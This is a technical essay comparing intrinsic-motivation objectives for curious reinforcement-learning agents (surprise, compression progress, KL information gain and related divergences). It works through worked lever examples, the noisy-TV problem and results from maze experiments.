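The choice of description language can determine whether an agent's total progress is finite or infinite. Theorists often treat this choice as harmless because the lengths of the shortest descriptions in any two suitable general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant number of bits. That bound applies to a single description, but total progress is a sum of differences between lengths, so small discrepancies can recur at every step. Viteri and colleagues construct two such languages that differ only in their shortest instructions. They measure a history by the combined length of a model and the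 instructions for rebuilding the history from that model. In one language, the model that minimizes this length is always a verbatim copy of the history. Each observation makes the copy out of date, and replacing it shortens the description by at least one bit, so every policy earns infinite total progress. In the other language, an empty model always minimizes the length, so after an initial correction the description can't be shortened further and every policy's total is finite.

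The reward also depends on the starting compressor. If it already contains the repeating pattern, there is no discovery left to reward. Schmidhuber illustrates this dependence with Schönberg's twelve-tone music, which people who have studied its principles tend to appreciate more than people who have not. Both groups hear the same sounds, but the first can find regularities that the second cannot.

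Computing time is the other main influence. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, which cannot beat guessing at the next digit from the last few. Yet a short program computes them all. An agent with the simple learner would find the digits as boring as noise, while one that searched through programs might make a large discovery. Schmidhuber also gives a version of the cost that charges for time directly:

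C(p, h) = length of p in bits + log₂(time p takes to compute h)

Under this measure, halving the running time is worth one bit. A program that is 10 bits shorter but takes 1,024 times as long is no improvement, and a program of the same length that runs eight times as fast earns 3 bits.

Another problem is that measuring progress exactly takes longer as the history grows, because the full history has to be re-encoded. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the systems built up to then had looked only at parts of it. They therefore lacked some of the protection against forgetting that the exact definition provides.

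Schmidhuber regards this dependence on the observer as a strength, since he wants to explain why different people find different things interesting. It is less welcome to a designer who wants an agent to learn about its environment, because two agents with the same history and the same remaining ignorance can earn very different rewards.

### Discoveries in old data

According to Schmidhuber, an agent can earn its reward by gathering new data and learning to compress them, or by finding a better way to compress data it already has. The agent with 64 stored bits could find the period while observing nothing and would still earn 50 bits. A mathematician who notices a pattern in an old table of numbers makes this second kind of progress.

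An ideal Bayesian agent cannot shorten its description of a history it has already observed. Its beliefs follow correctly from its prior and its history, so they change only when a new observation arrives. Suppose its prior gives a weight of 2⁻¹⁵ to the environment that produces the repeating pattern. By the limit on total surprise in deterministic environments, the 64 observations can then surprise it by at most 15 bits in total, so it never has a 65-bit description to shorten. Its code for a history h has length −log₂ ξ(h), and since the mixture ξ is the same before and after learning, encoding the history again saves nothing.

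Compression progress in its original form is thus a reward for agents with limited computing power. For an ideal agent, the reward has to depend on something else that changes, such as the agent's probabilities. Schmidhuber describes a 1995 system whose reward was proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictor's probabilities for the next event before and after it learned from an observation.

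Because the compressor has limited computation, an agent could also earn reward from puzzles it makes itself. Scrambled data can look like noise until the compressor finds the key and can compress it.

### Improvement on the three levers

The scores for the three levers depend on what information the compressor starts with and which bits count toward the code length. The table shows the total number of bits the compressor saves on ten observations from each lever, given the agent's actions. In the first two columns, the compressor has a correct model of each lever from the start and updates after every pull. In the last column, it starts by assigning equal probability to 0 and 1 for every bit, updates once after the tenth pull, and uses 3 bits to state a lever's rule. On the echo lever, the agent types a mixture of 0s and 1s.

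| Ten pulls of the same lever | Rules known, only prediction bits count | Rules known, model bits count too | Rules unknown, model bits count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise lever | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Secret lever | 1 bit | 0 bits | 6 bits |
| Echo lever | 0 bits | 0 bits | 7 bits |

The noise lever earns nothing in any column, as Schmidhuber wanted, with one small exception in the last column. Ten flips will all agree about once in 512 times, and the compressor would then save 6 bits by wrongly modelling the lever as always showing the same bit.

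Before it learns the rules, the compressor needs 10 bits for the secret lever. After the update it needs 3 bits for the rule and 1 for the secret, so it saves 6. For the echo lever it needs only the rule, so it saves 7. The echo lever is therefore briefly the most rewarding of the three, which is reasonable because the compressor had to learn its rule too. Once the compressor has learned the rule, typing more bits earns no further reward.

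The middle column is more troubling. The agent learns the secret but gets no reward, because storing the bit in the model takes as much space as recording it in the data. Compression rewards discovering regularities, and a single fact is not a regularity, even if it identifies the real environment.

### Two buttons and one compressor

Viteri and colleagues prove a result with a similar lesson. It concerns an agent using a machine with two buttons. On the first press, one button shows a bit q that distinguishes the two possible environments, and the other shows the result of a fair coin flip. From then on, the machine repeats its first output whichever button the agent presses, so the first press determines whether the agent ever learns q.

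The compressor in this example is ideal and has unlimited computing time. After every observation, it adopts the model that gives the shortest total encoding of the model and the data together. The agent maximises its expected total progress over an unlimited future, without discounting. The argument also depends on the compressor's language, starting model and background information being fixed before anyone chooses which button shows q.

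With either button, the agent sees a first bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, followed by endless copies of it. For a given policy, swapping the roles of the buttons changes neither the probability of any history nor the compressor's progress on it, so the policy's expected total stays the same. Suppose an optimal policy starts with button 1, and let button 0 be the one that shows q. The policy is still optimal, but the agent only ever sees copies of a single coin flip, and its best guess about q is right only half the time. A policy that started with button 0 would have learned q immediately. On the authors' criterion, which asks whether one policy's records could replace another's, the optimal policy explores strictly less well than the one that starts with button 0.

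The theorem covers every fixed language, so choosing a different one would not remove the problem. It also covers both finite and infinite totals. But it shows only that, for each compressor, at least one optimal policy fails in some arrangement of the buttons. Other optimal policies may do better in the same arrangement.

A reward for information gain about q would give one bit for the right button and nothing for the other, but only because its designer has specified what each button does. The compressor is not given this specification, and the history alone does not show that q is a fact about the environment while the coin flip is luck. Specifying the possible environments for the compressor could change its scores and break the symmetry the proof depends on. Viteri and colleagues leave open whether compression progress would still fail in that case.

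## The view that information about the environment is what to reward

A utility function based on surprise rewards the agent for seeing coin flips that teach it nothing about its environment, and one based on compression progress can give no reward for learning the secret bit. A more direct approach is to reward the agent when its observations change the weights it gives to the possible environments.

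The weights are worth learning about because, together with the candidates' forecasts, they determine what the agent expects from any course of action, including ones it has never tried. An observation that leaves all the weights unchanged may put the agent in a new situation, but the agent learns nothing from it about how its environment works.

### From experiments to actions

Statisticians had this idea long before anyone applied it to curious machines. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) measured the value of an experiment by how much its result is expected to lower the Shannon entropy of the experimenter's prior beliefs. He had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision.

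For example, suppose the secret lever has a worn copy that shows the true bit nine times in ten and the wrong bit otherwise. An agent that starts with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. After the first pull, it assigns probability 0.9 to the bit shown, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the agent gains 0.53 bits. A second pull agrees with the first 82% of the time. When they agree, the entropy falls to about 0.1 bits. When they disagree, the two results cancel out and the entropy returns to 1 bit. The expected entropy after two pulls is 0.26 bits, so the second pull adds only 0.21 bits on average.

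Choosing a sequence of actions is harder than choosing a single experiment, because each action also affects which experiments the agent can do next. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, addressed this by rewarding the agent for information gain. Their agent moved among a finite number of states. For each state and action, it estimated the transition probabilities from how often each state had followed. Its reward after each step was the amount by which its estimates had changed. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learned which actions led to large changes in the estimates, including actions that only brought the agent closer to states where it could learn something.

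One test environment had ten states and ten actions. In nine of the states, every action had a fixed result, and in the tenth, every action led to a random state. A curious agent learned to go to the tenth state as quickly as possible, because it didn't know the odds there and needed many visits to estimate them. Random exploration did much better at first, because the curious agent needed time to discover where it could learn. After 1,024 steps, the total divergence between the estimated and true probabilities was 2.97 for random exploration and 67.73 for the curious agent. After 262,144 steps, the figures were 1.07 and 0.35. In a larger environment with 100 states, the curious agent needed 26 million steps to learn as much as random exploration did in 1.6 billion. But random exploration is a weak baseline, and both environments had only one state worth studying.

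### The agent that maximises information gain

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter defined the corresponding ideal agent, KL-KSA. It works with any prior over any countable class of environments, including random ones, though they were most interested in the class of all computable stochastic environments. According to Aslanides and colleagues, KL-KSA differs from a Bayesian reward-maximiser only in its utility function.

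KL-KSA and the 1995 agent both aim to maximise information gain, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) treats their objectives as the same. However, the 1995 agent kept a single estimate of each transition probability and had no prior over environments.

To define KL-KSA's value function, fix a history h, a policy π and a future date m. Let ν^π be the probability distribution over what happens from h until m if the agent follows π in environment ν, and let ξ^π be the same distribution with the mixture in place of ν. The value of the policy, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states it, is

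V(π | h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · KL(ν^π ‖ ξ^π)

The value is high when the candidate environments would lead to very different histories under π, so that the average forecast fits none of them well.

This formula compares forecasts and doesn't mention any change in belief, but it equals the expected information gain. Consider a single step. When the agent takes action a and sees o, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each ν by ν(o | ha)/ξ(o | ha). The divergence from the old belief to the new one is therefore

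G(o) = Σ_ν w(ν | hao) · log₂ [ν(o | ha) / ξ(o | ha)]

The agent expects to see o with probability ξ(o | ha), so its expected gain is the sum of ξ(o | ha) · G(o) over all observations. By Bayes' rule again, ξ(o | ha) · w(ν | hao) equals w(ν | h) · ν(o | ha). Substituting this gives

Σ_o ξ(o | ha) · G(o) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Σ_o ν(o | ha) · log₂ [ν(o | ha) / ξ(o | ha)]

The inner sum on the right is the divergence of ν's forecast from the mixture's, so the right-hand side is the value function for one step. The same argument works with a sequence of observations in place of o, because the policy's action probabilities appear in both ν^π and ξ^π and cancel.

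Splitting the logarithm shows how this objective differs from the Shannon agent's. For one step,

expected gain = H(ξ(· | ha)) − Σ_ν w(ν | h) · H(ν(· | ha))

The Shannon agent's reward is the entropy of its forecast of the next observation. KL-KSA subtracts the entropy that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which environment it was in. The difference is the mutual information between the next observation and the identity of the environment. In deterministic environments the subtracted entropy is zero, so the two agents have the same objective.

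For the first pull of each lever, the terms are as follows.

| Lever | Entropy of the forecast | Average entropy if the environment were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise lever | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Secret lever | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Worn copy of the secret lever | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Echo lever | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The agent never gets a reward from the noise lever or the echo lever, and it gets one from the secret lever only on the first pull. A KL-KSA agent that plans one step ahead therefore pulls the secret lever first.

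Orseau and colleagues also prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps.

### Why splitting the evidence earns nothing extra

An agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in any particular direction. If it expected an observation to raise the weight of some environment on average, it should have given that environment more weight already. Bayes' rule guarantees this:

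Σ_o ξ(o | ha) · w(ν | hao) = w(ν | h)

It follows that the expected divergence from the old belief to the new one equals the expected fall in entropy, which is Lindley's measure:

expected gain = H(w(· | h)) − Σ_o ξ(o | ha) · H(w(· | hao))

Now add up the expected gains over T steps. The entropy left after one step is the entropy at the start of the next, so all the intermediate entropies cancel. Writing E for the expected value and h_T for the history after T steps, the total is

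expected total gain = H(w) − E[H(w(· | h_T))]

where H(w) is the entropy of the prior. The identity assumes that this entropy is finite, which is not guaranteed for a prior over infinitely many environments. The total depends only on how uncertain the agent was at the start and how uncertain it expects to be at the end. It makes no difference whether the evidence arrives all at once or in many small pieces.

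In the earlier two-button example, the agent expects 1 + 1 bits if it starts with the left button and 1.5 + 0.5 bits if it starts with the right, so the total is 2 bits in either order. The order did matter to the Square agent that added up its utility step by step.

The divergence and the fall in entropy are equal on average, but they can differ for a particular history. Suppose the worn lever shows a 1 and then a 0, which returns the agent to its initial even odds. Its entropy falls by 0.53 bits and then rises by the same amount, for a total of zero, while the two divergences are 0.53 and 0.74 bits, for a total of 1.27. If both pulls show the same digit, the entropy falls by about 0.9 bits in total, while the divergences add up to only 0.63. Both measures average 0.74 bits over all possible results, so an agent that maximises expected value makes the same choices under either one. A designer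 who wants a reward that is never negative can use the divergence.

Discounting makes the agent prefer to learn sooner but gives it no reason to split up the evidence. Viteri and colleagues rewrite the discounted sum of gains as a weighted average of how much the agent expects to have learned by each future date. Anything the agent learns earlier counts toward more of those dates.

### Four measures of a change in belief

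Storck and colleagues tried three measures of how much their agent's estimates had changed: the sum of the absolute differences, the change in entropy, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They wrote that the choice "should not make an essential difference", because all three shrink in proportion to 1/c once the agent has tried an action c times.

This is wrong for the divergence, which shrinks in proportion to 1/c². If 100 flips of a coin have come up half heads and half tails, one more flip changes the estimates by a total of about 0.01, and the divergence is about 0.00007 bits. After 1,000 flips, the figures are 0.001 and 0.0000007. Without discounting, an agent rewarded for absolute differences could therefore collect unlimited reward from a single coin, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. The total reward from the divergence would be finite, because the sum of 1/c² is finite.

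Statisticians do not all agree on what counts as a valid measure of information either, according to *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007), which proposes a minimal set of requirements. Under these requirements, measuring information amounts to measuring how much likelihood ratios vary. A likelihood ratio compares the probabilities of the same result under two candidate environments. For the noise lever this ratio is always 1, so every such measure assigns it zero information. But variation can be measured in many ways, which may rank two informative experiments differently.

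Viteri and colleagues compare four rewards for a single update of the agent's beliefs. Let q(ν) be the weight of environment ν before the observation and p(ν) its weight afterwards. The rewards are

information = Σ_ν p(ν) · log₂ [p(ν) / q(ν)]

Brier = Σ_ν (p(ν) − q(ν))²

Hellinger = Σ_ν (√p(ν) − √q(ν))²

absolute = Σ_ν |p(ν) − q(ν)|

The Brier reward is named after a method of scoring forecasts by their squared error. The Hellinger and absolute rewards come from Orseau and colleagues' 2013 paper. All four rewards are zero if the weights don't change, so the noise lever and the echo lever always give zero reward. The first pull of the secret lever gives 1 bit of information, a Brier reward of 0.5, a Hellinger reward of about 0.59 and an absolute reward of 1.

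### Four bits at once or three in turn

The four rewards agree on the levers, but Viteri and colleagues give an example in which the rewards differ on which of two actions is better. There are sixteen equally likely environments, one for each four-bit string. The agent's first action is either FULL or PARTIAL. FULL reveals all four bits in one observation. PARTIAL reveals the first bit immediately and the second and third bits at the next two steps, whatever the agent does. The agent can't switch after the first action, so an agent that chooses PARTIAL never learns the fourth bit.

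FULL is clearly the better way to learn. The first three bits of its record give everything that PARTIAL would have shown, so no decision would go better with the evidence from PARTIAL. Someone with only the record from PARTIAL would have to guess the fourth bit and would be wrong half the time.

The table gives the undiscounted totals. The schedule in its middle column, where the agent learns all four bits one at a time, is not in the original example.

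| Reward | FULL: four bits at once | Four bits, one at a time | PARTIAL: three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 4 | 3 |

The information and Brier rewards favour FULL, but the Hellinger and absolute rewards favour PARTIAL. The middle column shows why, since the option there leaves the agent with exactly the same knowledge as FULL but has higher Hellinger and absolute rewards.

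Under the absolute reward, FULL earns 15/8, or 1.875, because the weight of the true environment rises by 15/16, from 1/16 to 1, and the other fifteen environments lose 15/16 between them. No single update can earn more than 2, because the total weight gained and the total weight lost are each at most 1. Under PARTIAL, each bit rules out half of the remaining environments. These lose a total weight of 1/2 and the survivors gain the same amount, so each bit earns 1 and the three together earn 3. The second bit takes away half of the weight that the first bit gave to the survivors, and the reward counts this weight again as it moves. The Hellinger reward has the same flaw. Each bit earns 2 − √2, or about 0.59, so three bits earn about 1.76, which is more than the 1.5 for learning everything at once.

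The Brier reward avoids the problem because its expected value telescopes, like that of the information reward. Since the agent's weights do not change on average, their expected squared change equals the expected rise in the sum of their squares. That sum starts at 1/16. FULL raises it to 1, for a reward of 15/16. PARTIAL leaves two environments with a weight of 1/2 each, which raises the sum to 1/2, for a reward of 7/16.

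A sufficiently impatient agent would choose FULL under any of the four rewards, because the reward from PARTIAL comes later. But it would have to be quite impatient, with a discount factor below about 0.56 under the absolute reward or about 0.85 under the Hellinger reward.

Viteri and colleagues consider rewards that telescope, so that the agent's total reward is the expected rise in some score of its beliefs. They prove that if there are finitely many environments, all with positive prior weight, and the score is continuous and strictly convex, then a policy that provides strictly better evidence always earns a strictly higher total. Strict convexity roughly means that the score is higher for more definite beliefs. Negative entropy and the sum of squared weights are both such scores. The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many environments. In one of their examples, the agent can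 ask at the start whether an alarm will ever ring. Over an unlimited future without discounting, every policy earns two bits, whether or not it asks.

### Copies and rare answers

The result for finite classes covers both the information reward and the Brier reward, but there are other reasons to choose between them. The Brier reward depends on whether the list of environments contains copies. Suppose the two candidates for the secret bit each appear twice on the list, under different names, so that there are four entries, each with a weight of 1/4. Pulling the secret lever raises two weights to 1/2 and lowers two to zero. The Brier reward is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, half of what it was without the copies, although the agent has learned the same thing. The information reward is still 1 bit.

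This matters for agents like AIXI, whose mixture can be defined as a sum over programs, because many different programs behave in exactly the same way. If some environments have more copies than others, the Brier reward gives less weight to questions that distinguish the heavily copied ones. The Hellinger and absolute rewards are not sensitive to copies, but they give an agent extra reward for splitting up the evidence. Of the four, only the information reward avoids both problems.

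The two telescoping rewards can also rank two experiments differently when neither is clearly better. Suppose again that there are sixteen equally likely environments, and the agent can run one of two tests. The even test divides them into two groups of eight. The uneven test gives one result for fourteen of them and a unique result for each of the other two.

| | Even test | Uneven test |
|---|---|---|
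| Information | 1 bit | 0.67 bits |
| Brier | 1/16 | 2/16 |
| Chance of then guessing the environment correctly | 2/16 | 3/16 |

The Brier reward leads the agent to choose the right test if it has to name the environment immediately afterwards. But if the agent can keep asking yes-or-no questions, the even test is a better start, because it always leaves eight candidates, while the uneven test usually leaves fourteen. The information reward therefore suits an agent that will keep investigating, which is how Orseau and colleagues think of theirs.

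The information reward does not depend on how important a fact is. Suppose the designer's list combines 1,024 equally likely carpet patterns with two equally likely laws of motion. Learning the pattern is worth 10 bits and learning the law is worth 1, so an agent with time for only one will study the carpet. The designer can avoid this by rewarding only changes in the agent's beliefs about the law, but must then decide in advance which question matters.

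## Can the objective tell noise from ignorance?

In theory, the information reward has a clear advantage over surprise because it gives the agent nothing for watching the noise lever. Outside a small example, this advantage depends on which facts the designer counts as worth learning and which candidate environments the designer has the agent consider.

### Surprise is information plus noise

Rearranging the formula for KL-KSA's expected gain gives a simple identity:

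expected surprise = expected information gain + noise

The noise term is the average entropy the next observation would still have for someone who knew the environment. The Shannon agent seeks the sum of noise and information, while KL-KSA seeks only the information.

The two agents make the same choices if every candidate environment is deterministic, but a deterministic real environment is not enough. Suppose a lever always shows 1, but the agent gives a weight of 1/2 to it being a fair coin, 1/4 to it always showing 0, and 1/4 to it always showing 1. The first pull then has an expected surprise of 1 bit but an expected information gain of only half a bit.

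Noise causes problems only when some actions bring more of it than others. If a camera adds equally strong static to every picture in an otherwise deterministic environment, the noise term is the same for every action, so the Shannon agent and KL-KSA still rank their actions in the same order.

The gap between the two rewards also widens with time. Over any number of steps, the expected information totals at most the entropy of the prior, while the noise has no such limit. The table shows the expected totals, in bits, for repeated pulls of the worn copy of the secret lever, which shows the true bit nine times in ten.

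| Pulls | Surprise | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.69 | 1.00 | 4.69 |
| 100 | 47.90 | 1.00 | 46.90 |

Ten pulls settle the secret almost completely, but the next ninety give the Shannon agent another 42 bits.

### Hooked on noise

Researchers in deep learning call this weakness the noisy TV problem. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) cites Schmidhuber's work and a large 2018 study of curiosity-driven learning by Yuri Burda and colleagues. Orseau had already used the image in 2013, when he described his detuned television to MIRI and added that one could consider the agent's fixation a form of "self-delusion".

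Aslanides and colleagues compared the three knowledge-seeking agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. At each step, an agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stands still. It sees only which of the four adjacent tiles are walls, and it receives a reward of −1 for an ordinary step or −10 for walking into a wall. One tile hides a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 three times in four. The knowledge-seekers don't value these rewards, but they use them as evidence, because the dispenser otherwise looks like an empty tile. Before each action, the agent simulates 600 possible futures, looking six steps ahead.

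In one experiment, Aslanides placed a noise source next to the starting position. It showed random signals from a set so large that each signal was less probable than anything else the agent expected to see. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched it, while KL-KSA explored normally.

An ordinary observation in this maze combines one of 16 wall patterns with one of three rewards, so there are at most 48 combinations. The expected surprise of an ordinary step is therefore at most log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits. A source needs only 49 equally likely signals to have more expected surprise than every other tile at every step, so the experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

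The runs without a special noise source are more informative. Aslanides gave the agents two kinds of beliefs. With the first, they knew the maze and the dispenser's payout rate but not its location. With the second, they had separate beliefs about every tile and had to learn the layout, the number of dispensers and the payout rates. The table shows the average and standard deviation, over 50 runs, of the percentage of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps.

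| Agent | Separate beliefs about every tile | Only the dispenser's location unknown |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8 ± 0.9 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square-KSA | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon-KSA | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

In the right-hand column, the dispenser acts as a noisy television. Once an agent has found it, the payouts are the only thing in the maze that it can't predict, and each one carries 0.81 bits of surprise on average. The Shannon and Square agents therefore stay on that tile. KL-KSA has nothing left to learn and starts to move at random, which takes it to a few more tiles. Its lead of 11 points, a little over twice the standard error, is therefore partly due to random movement. The score counts tiles visited, not facts learned, so KL-KSA's 77% doesn't mean that it failed to learn.

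The left-hand column is better evidence, because there the agent can learn something from every unvisited tile. But KL-KSA's 26-point lead over the Shannon agent overstates the effect of noise. Aslanides attributes part of the Shannon agent's poor score to the planning algorithm, which requires the highest possible utility as an input. The Shannon utility has no upper limit, so the programmer has to guess one, and a bad guess leads to bad plans. The Square agent's utility is bounded, and it scored 14 points higher than the Shannon agent. The 12-point gap between the Square agent and KL-KSA is a fairer estimate of the effect of noise in this maze.

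In the same software, when only the dispenser's location was unknown, the Shannon and Square agents collected more reward than a reward-maximising agent with the same beliefs. Part of the reason is that the noisiest tile happened to be the one with the reward. But Aslanides expected the reward-maximiser to do at least as well as any other agent with those beliefs. He considered a programming error and a quirk of the planner, found both implausible, and left the result unexplained. Until someone explains it, small differences between agents in these experiments deserve some caution.

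Orseau and colleagues also ran toy experiments with KL-KSA and report that it behaved as they expected.

### The face of a die and the law of a die

Orseau and colleagues write that KL-KSA "does not consider noise to be information". This is true of information about the environment, meaning a fixed rule that produces observations. But if a designer applies the same formula to information about something else, noise can earn a reward.

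Suppose an agent throws a fair die and then looks at it, and its reward is the information it gains about which face is up. Before it looks, six faces are equally likely, and afterwards only one is possible, so it gains ln 6, or about 1.79 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The next throw makes the agent uncertain again, so the next look earns another 1.79 nats. In the identity, the face now takes the place of the environment. Someone who knew the face would know exactly what the agent was about to see, so the noise term is zero and all the surprise counts as information. After 100 throws, the agent has earned about 179 nats but knows no more about how the die behaves than at the start.

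If the reward is instead the information the agent gains about the probabilities of the die's faces, a die that the agent knows to be fair gives it no reward. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the die is fair or that it shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. The first throw has an expected surprise of about 1.71 nats, but only about 0.065 nats of this is information about the probabilities. The total information the agent expects to gain can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, no matter how often it throws the die.

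An agent that doesn't know the odds therefore has a good reason to watch noise for a while. If it considers every bias of the noise lever equally likely, the first pull has an expected gain of about 0.28 bits. After 100 pulls with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the expected gain from the next pull is only about 0.007 bits. This fits Orseau's remark to MIRI that the 2013 agent would probably not focus "for too long on the same source of information". In the maze experiments, KL-KSA likewise kept learning from tiles it had already visited, because each visit slightly improved its estimate of how often that tile gives a reward.

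When part of the world is hidden, it matters whether an agent is trying to learn the current state or the laws that govern it. Aslanides and colleagues model the environment as having a hidden state that can change at every step, but KL-KSA tries to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in. An agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the current state can earn that reward forever from anything that keeps changing out of sight, such as a deck of cards that someone shuffles after every look.

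Information about a changing state can be useful even if it soon goes out of date. A robot, for example, has to check the traffic each time it crosses a road. But it checks the traffic in order to cross, and an agent whose only goal is information has no such reason to prefer the traffic to the cards.

### The same forecasts from different candidates

Even when the agent is rewarded for information about the environment, its list of candidates determines what counts as noise. Suppose the agent will pull the noise lever at most T times. One designer gives it a single candidate, in which the lever is a fair coin. Another gives it 2^T equally weighted deterministic candidates, one for each possible sequence of T bits.

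Both agents give each bit a probability of one half, whatever has come before, so no observation could show that one predicts better than the other. But the agent with the single candidate learns nothing from the lever, while the agent with 2^T candidates gains one bit of information from every pull, because each pull rules out half of the remaining sequences. With only deterministic candidates, information gain equals surprise, so KL-KSA seeks out noise just as the Shannon agent does.

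The information reward therefore depends on both the mixture ξ and how the designer divides it into candidates. If two divisions produce the same forecasts, observations can't show which is right. Aslanides is correct that knowledge is an objective quantity once the designer has fixed the candidates and their weights, but that choice can determine whether a coin flip counts as knowledge.

Adding the fair coin to the long list does not solve the problem. Suppose the coin gets half the weight and the 2^T sequences share the other half equally. Each outcome is as likely under the coin as under the sequences taken together, so the coin's weight stays at one half. The agent gains half a bit per pull, on average, for all T pulls.

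The class that Orseau and colleagues favour, which contains all computable stochastic environments, handles a fair coin better in the long run. Its candidates include the fair coin itself and infinitely many preset sequences. A finite number of these sequences carry nearly all the sequences' weight, and a real coin sooner or later contradicts every one of that finite number. The weight then moves to the fair coin, and further flips stop providing information. This argument requires the real environment to be among the candidates, which Aslanides calls the only strong assumption in this setting. If the lever is really random and every candidate is deterministic, there is no correct candidate for the weight to move to.

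A list of candidates can also lead the agent to make the opposite mistake and treat its own ignorance as noise. If its only candidate for the secret lever is a fair coin, the agent expects no information from the lever and has no reason to pull it. Pulling the lever wouldn't help, because an agent with a single candidate can't change its beliefs. After a hundred 1s in a row, it would still give the next 1 a probability of one half.

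### Noise in the measurement

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* argues more pessimistically that agents can get stuck under any information-based reward, and that changing the agent will probably not solve the problem. This claim is too strong for KL-KSA with a suitable list of candidates, since the information the agent can get from any one coin shrinks toward zero. The claim does apply to rewards for information about a changing state.

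As a remedy, it suggests changing the environment so that every action uses energy and the agent has to leave its favourite spot to recharge. In one version, an agent that runs low on energy loses precise control of its movements. This discourages an agent that seeks empowerment from running low, because empowerment is a reward for how strongly its actions determine what happens next. But it could encourage a surprise-seeker to run low, because unreliable movements are harder to predict and would increase its reward.

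An ideal agent can calculate exactly how its beliefs have changed, but a trained system usually has to estimate its own improvement from limited data, which adds noise. This seems to have mattered in a case that Amayuelas and colleagues describe. WorldLLM, which Guillaume Levy and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a language model to write and revise hypotheses about how an environment responds to actions. Among the curiosity rewards that guided the choice of actions, prediction error worked best. A version based on learning progress did worse, which Amayuelas and colleagues attribute to problems with estimating that progress.

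WorldLLM's result is consistent with the theory, but it shows that a reward that ignores noise in theory can perform worse in practice than one that doesn't. In an environment with little noise, prediction error is a good guide to what the system doesn't yet know, while learning progress is the difference between two measurements and so contains the errors of both. Suppose a model's loss has a standard deviation of 1 across observations, and the designer averages 25 independent losses before an update and 25 after it. The difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.28, so the system can't reliably detect an improvement much smaller than that.

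Eric Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) found another limit. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, Elmoznino's team trained a policy to maximise the learning progress of a model with fixed weights, which improves its predictions only by reading new data. The method worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment, which is a serious restriction for an agent that has to act to learn.

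Other recent systems try to reward the agent directly for reducing its ignorance. SENSEI trains a model of its environment and explores where gaps in what the model has learned make it most uncertain. AutoDiscovery, by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues, has a language model estimate how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the search when that estimate changes.

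Noise can still produce this second kind of reward if the language model's answers vary from one request to the next. Suppose an experiment teaches the model nothing, but its stated belief happens to move from 0.5 to 0.6. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two answers is about 0.03 bits, and such random changes add up because a divergence is never negative. Random rises and falls in entropy would cancel out on average. The two measures have the same expected value for an ideal Bayesian agent, but rewarding the fall in entropy is safer when the system's reports of its own beliefs are noisy.

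Amayuelas and colleagues apply a similar distinction to language-model agents, arguing that varied output is not curiosity unless the agent also gets better at predicting how the environment responds. They criticize a 2025 training method by Runpeng Dai and colleagues that gives a model a bonus for responses it finds improbable, since a model can be unsure what it will write next for reasons unrelated to its environment. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test in which one agent receives a controlled set of observations and a comparison agent does not. If the first agent has learned about the environment, its errors in predicting the environment's new responses should fall more than the comparison agent's. Observations of pure noise would not produce that difference.

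## Is the objective well defined and finite?

We can predict what a curious agent will do only if every policy has a definite, finite expected utility and some policy has the highest one. For most of the objectives, a fixed end date guarantees both conditions. If there are finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many possible histories up to a date m steps ahead, and therefore finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a finite horizon for this reason. Both conditions are harder to guarantee when the horizon is infinite.

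### How large the total can get

The Square utility of a whole history, −ξ(h), lies between −1 and 0, and so does its expected value. The utility can only rise as the history gets longer, so it approaches a limit. But good and bad policies may have the same limit. The utility of any policy that pulls the noise lever forever approaches the maximum of 0, whether or not the policy ever pulls the secret lever. The version that adds up −ξ(o | ha) over steps has no lower bound without discounting, because each pull of the echo lever adds −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total stays between −10 and 0.

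Total Shannon surprise can grow without bound. The noise lever gives one bit of surprise per pull. An agent that pulls it at every step and an agent that pulls it once every hundred steps therefore both have an infinite expected total, so the objective cannot rank the two policies.

As stated earlier, total surprise in a deterministic environment μ is at most −log₂ w(μ) bits, which is always finite. The expected total can still be infinite, because the agent averages over all the environments it considers possible. Averaging the limit −log₂ w(ν) over these environments, with weights w(ν), gives the entropy of the prior.

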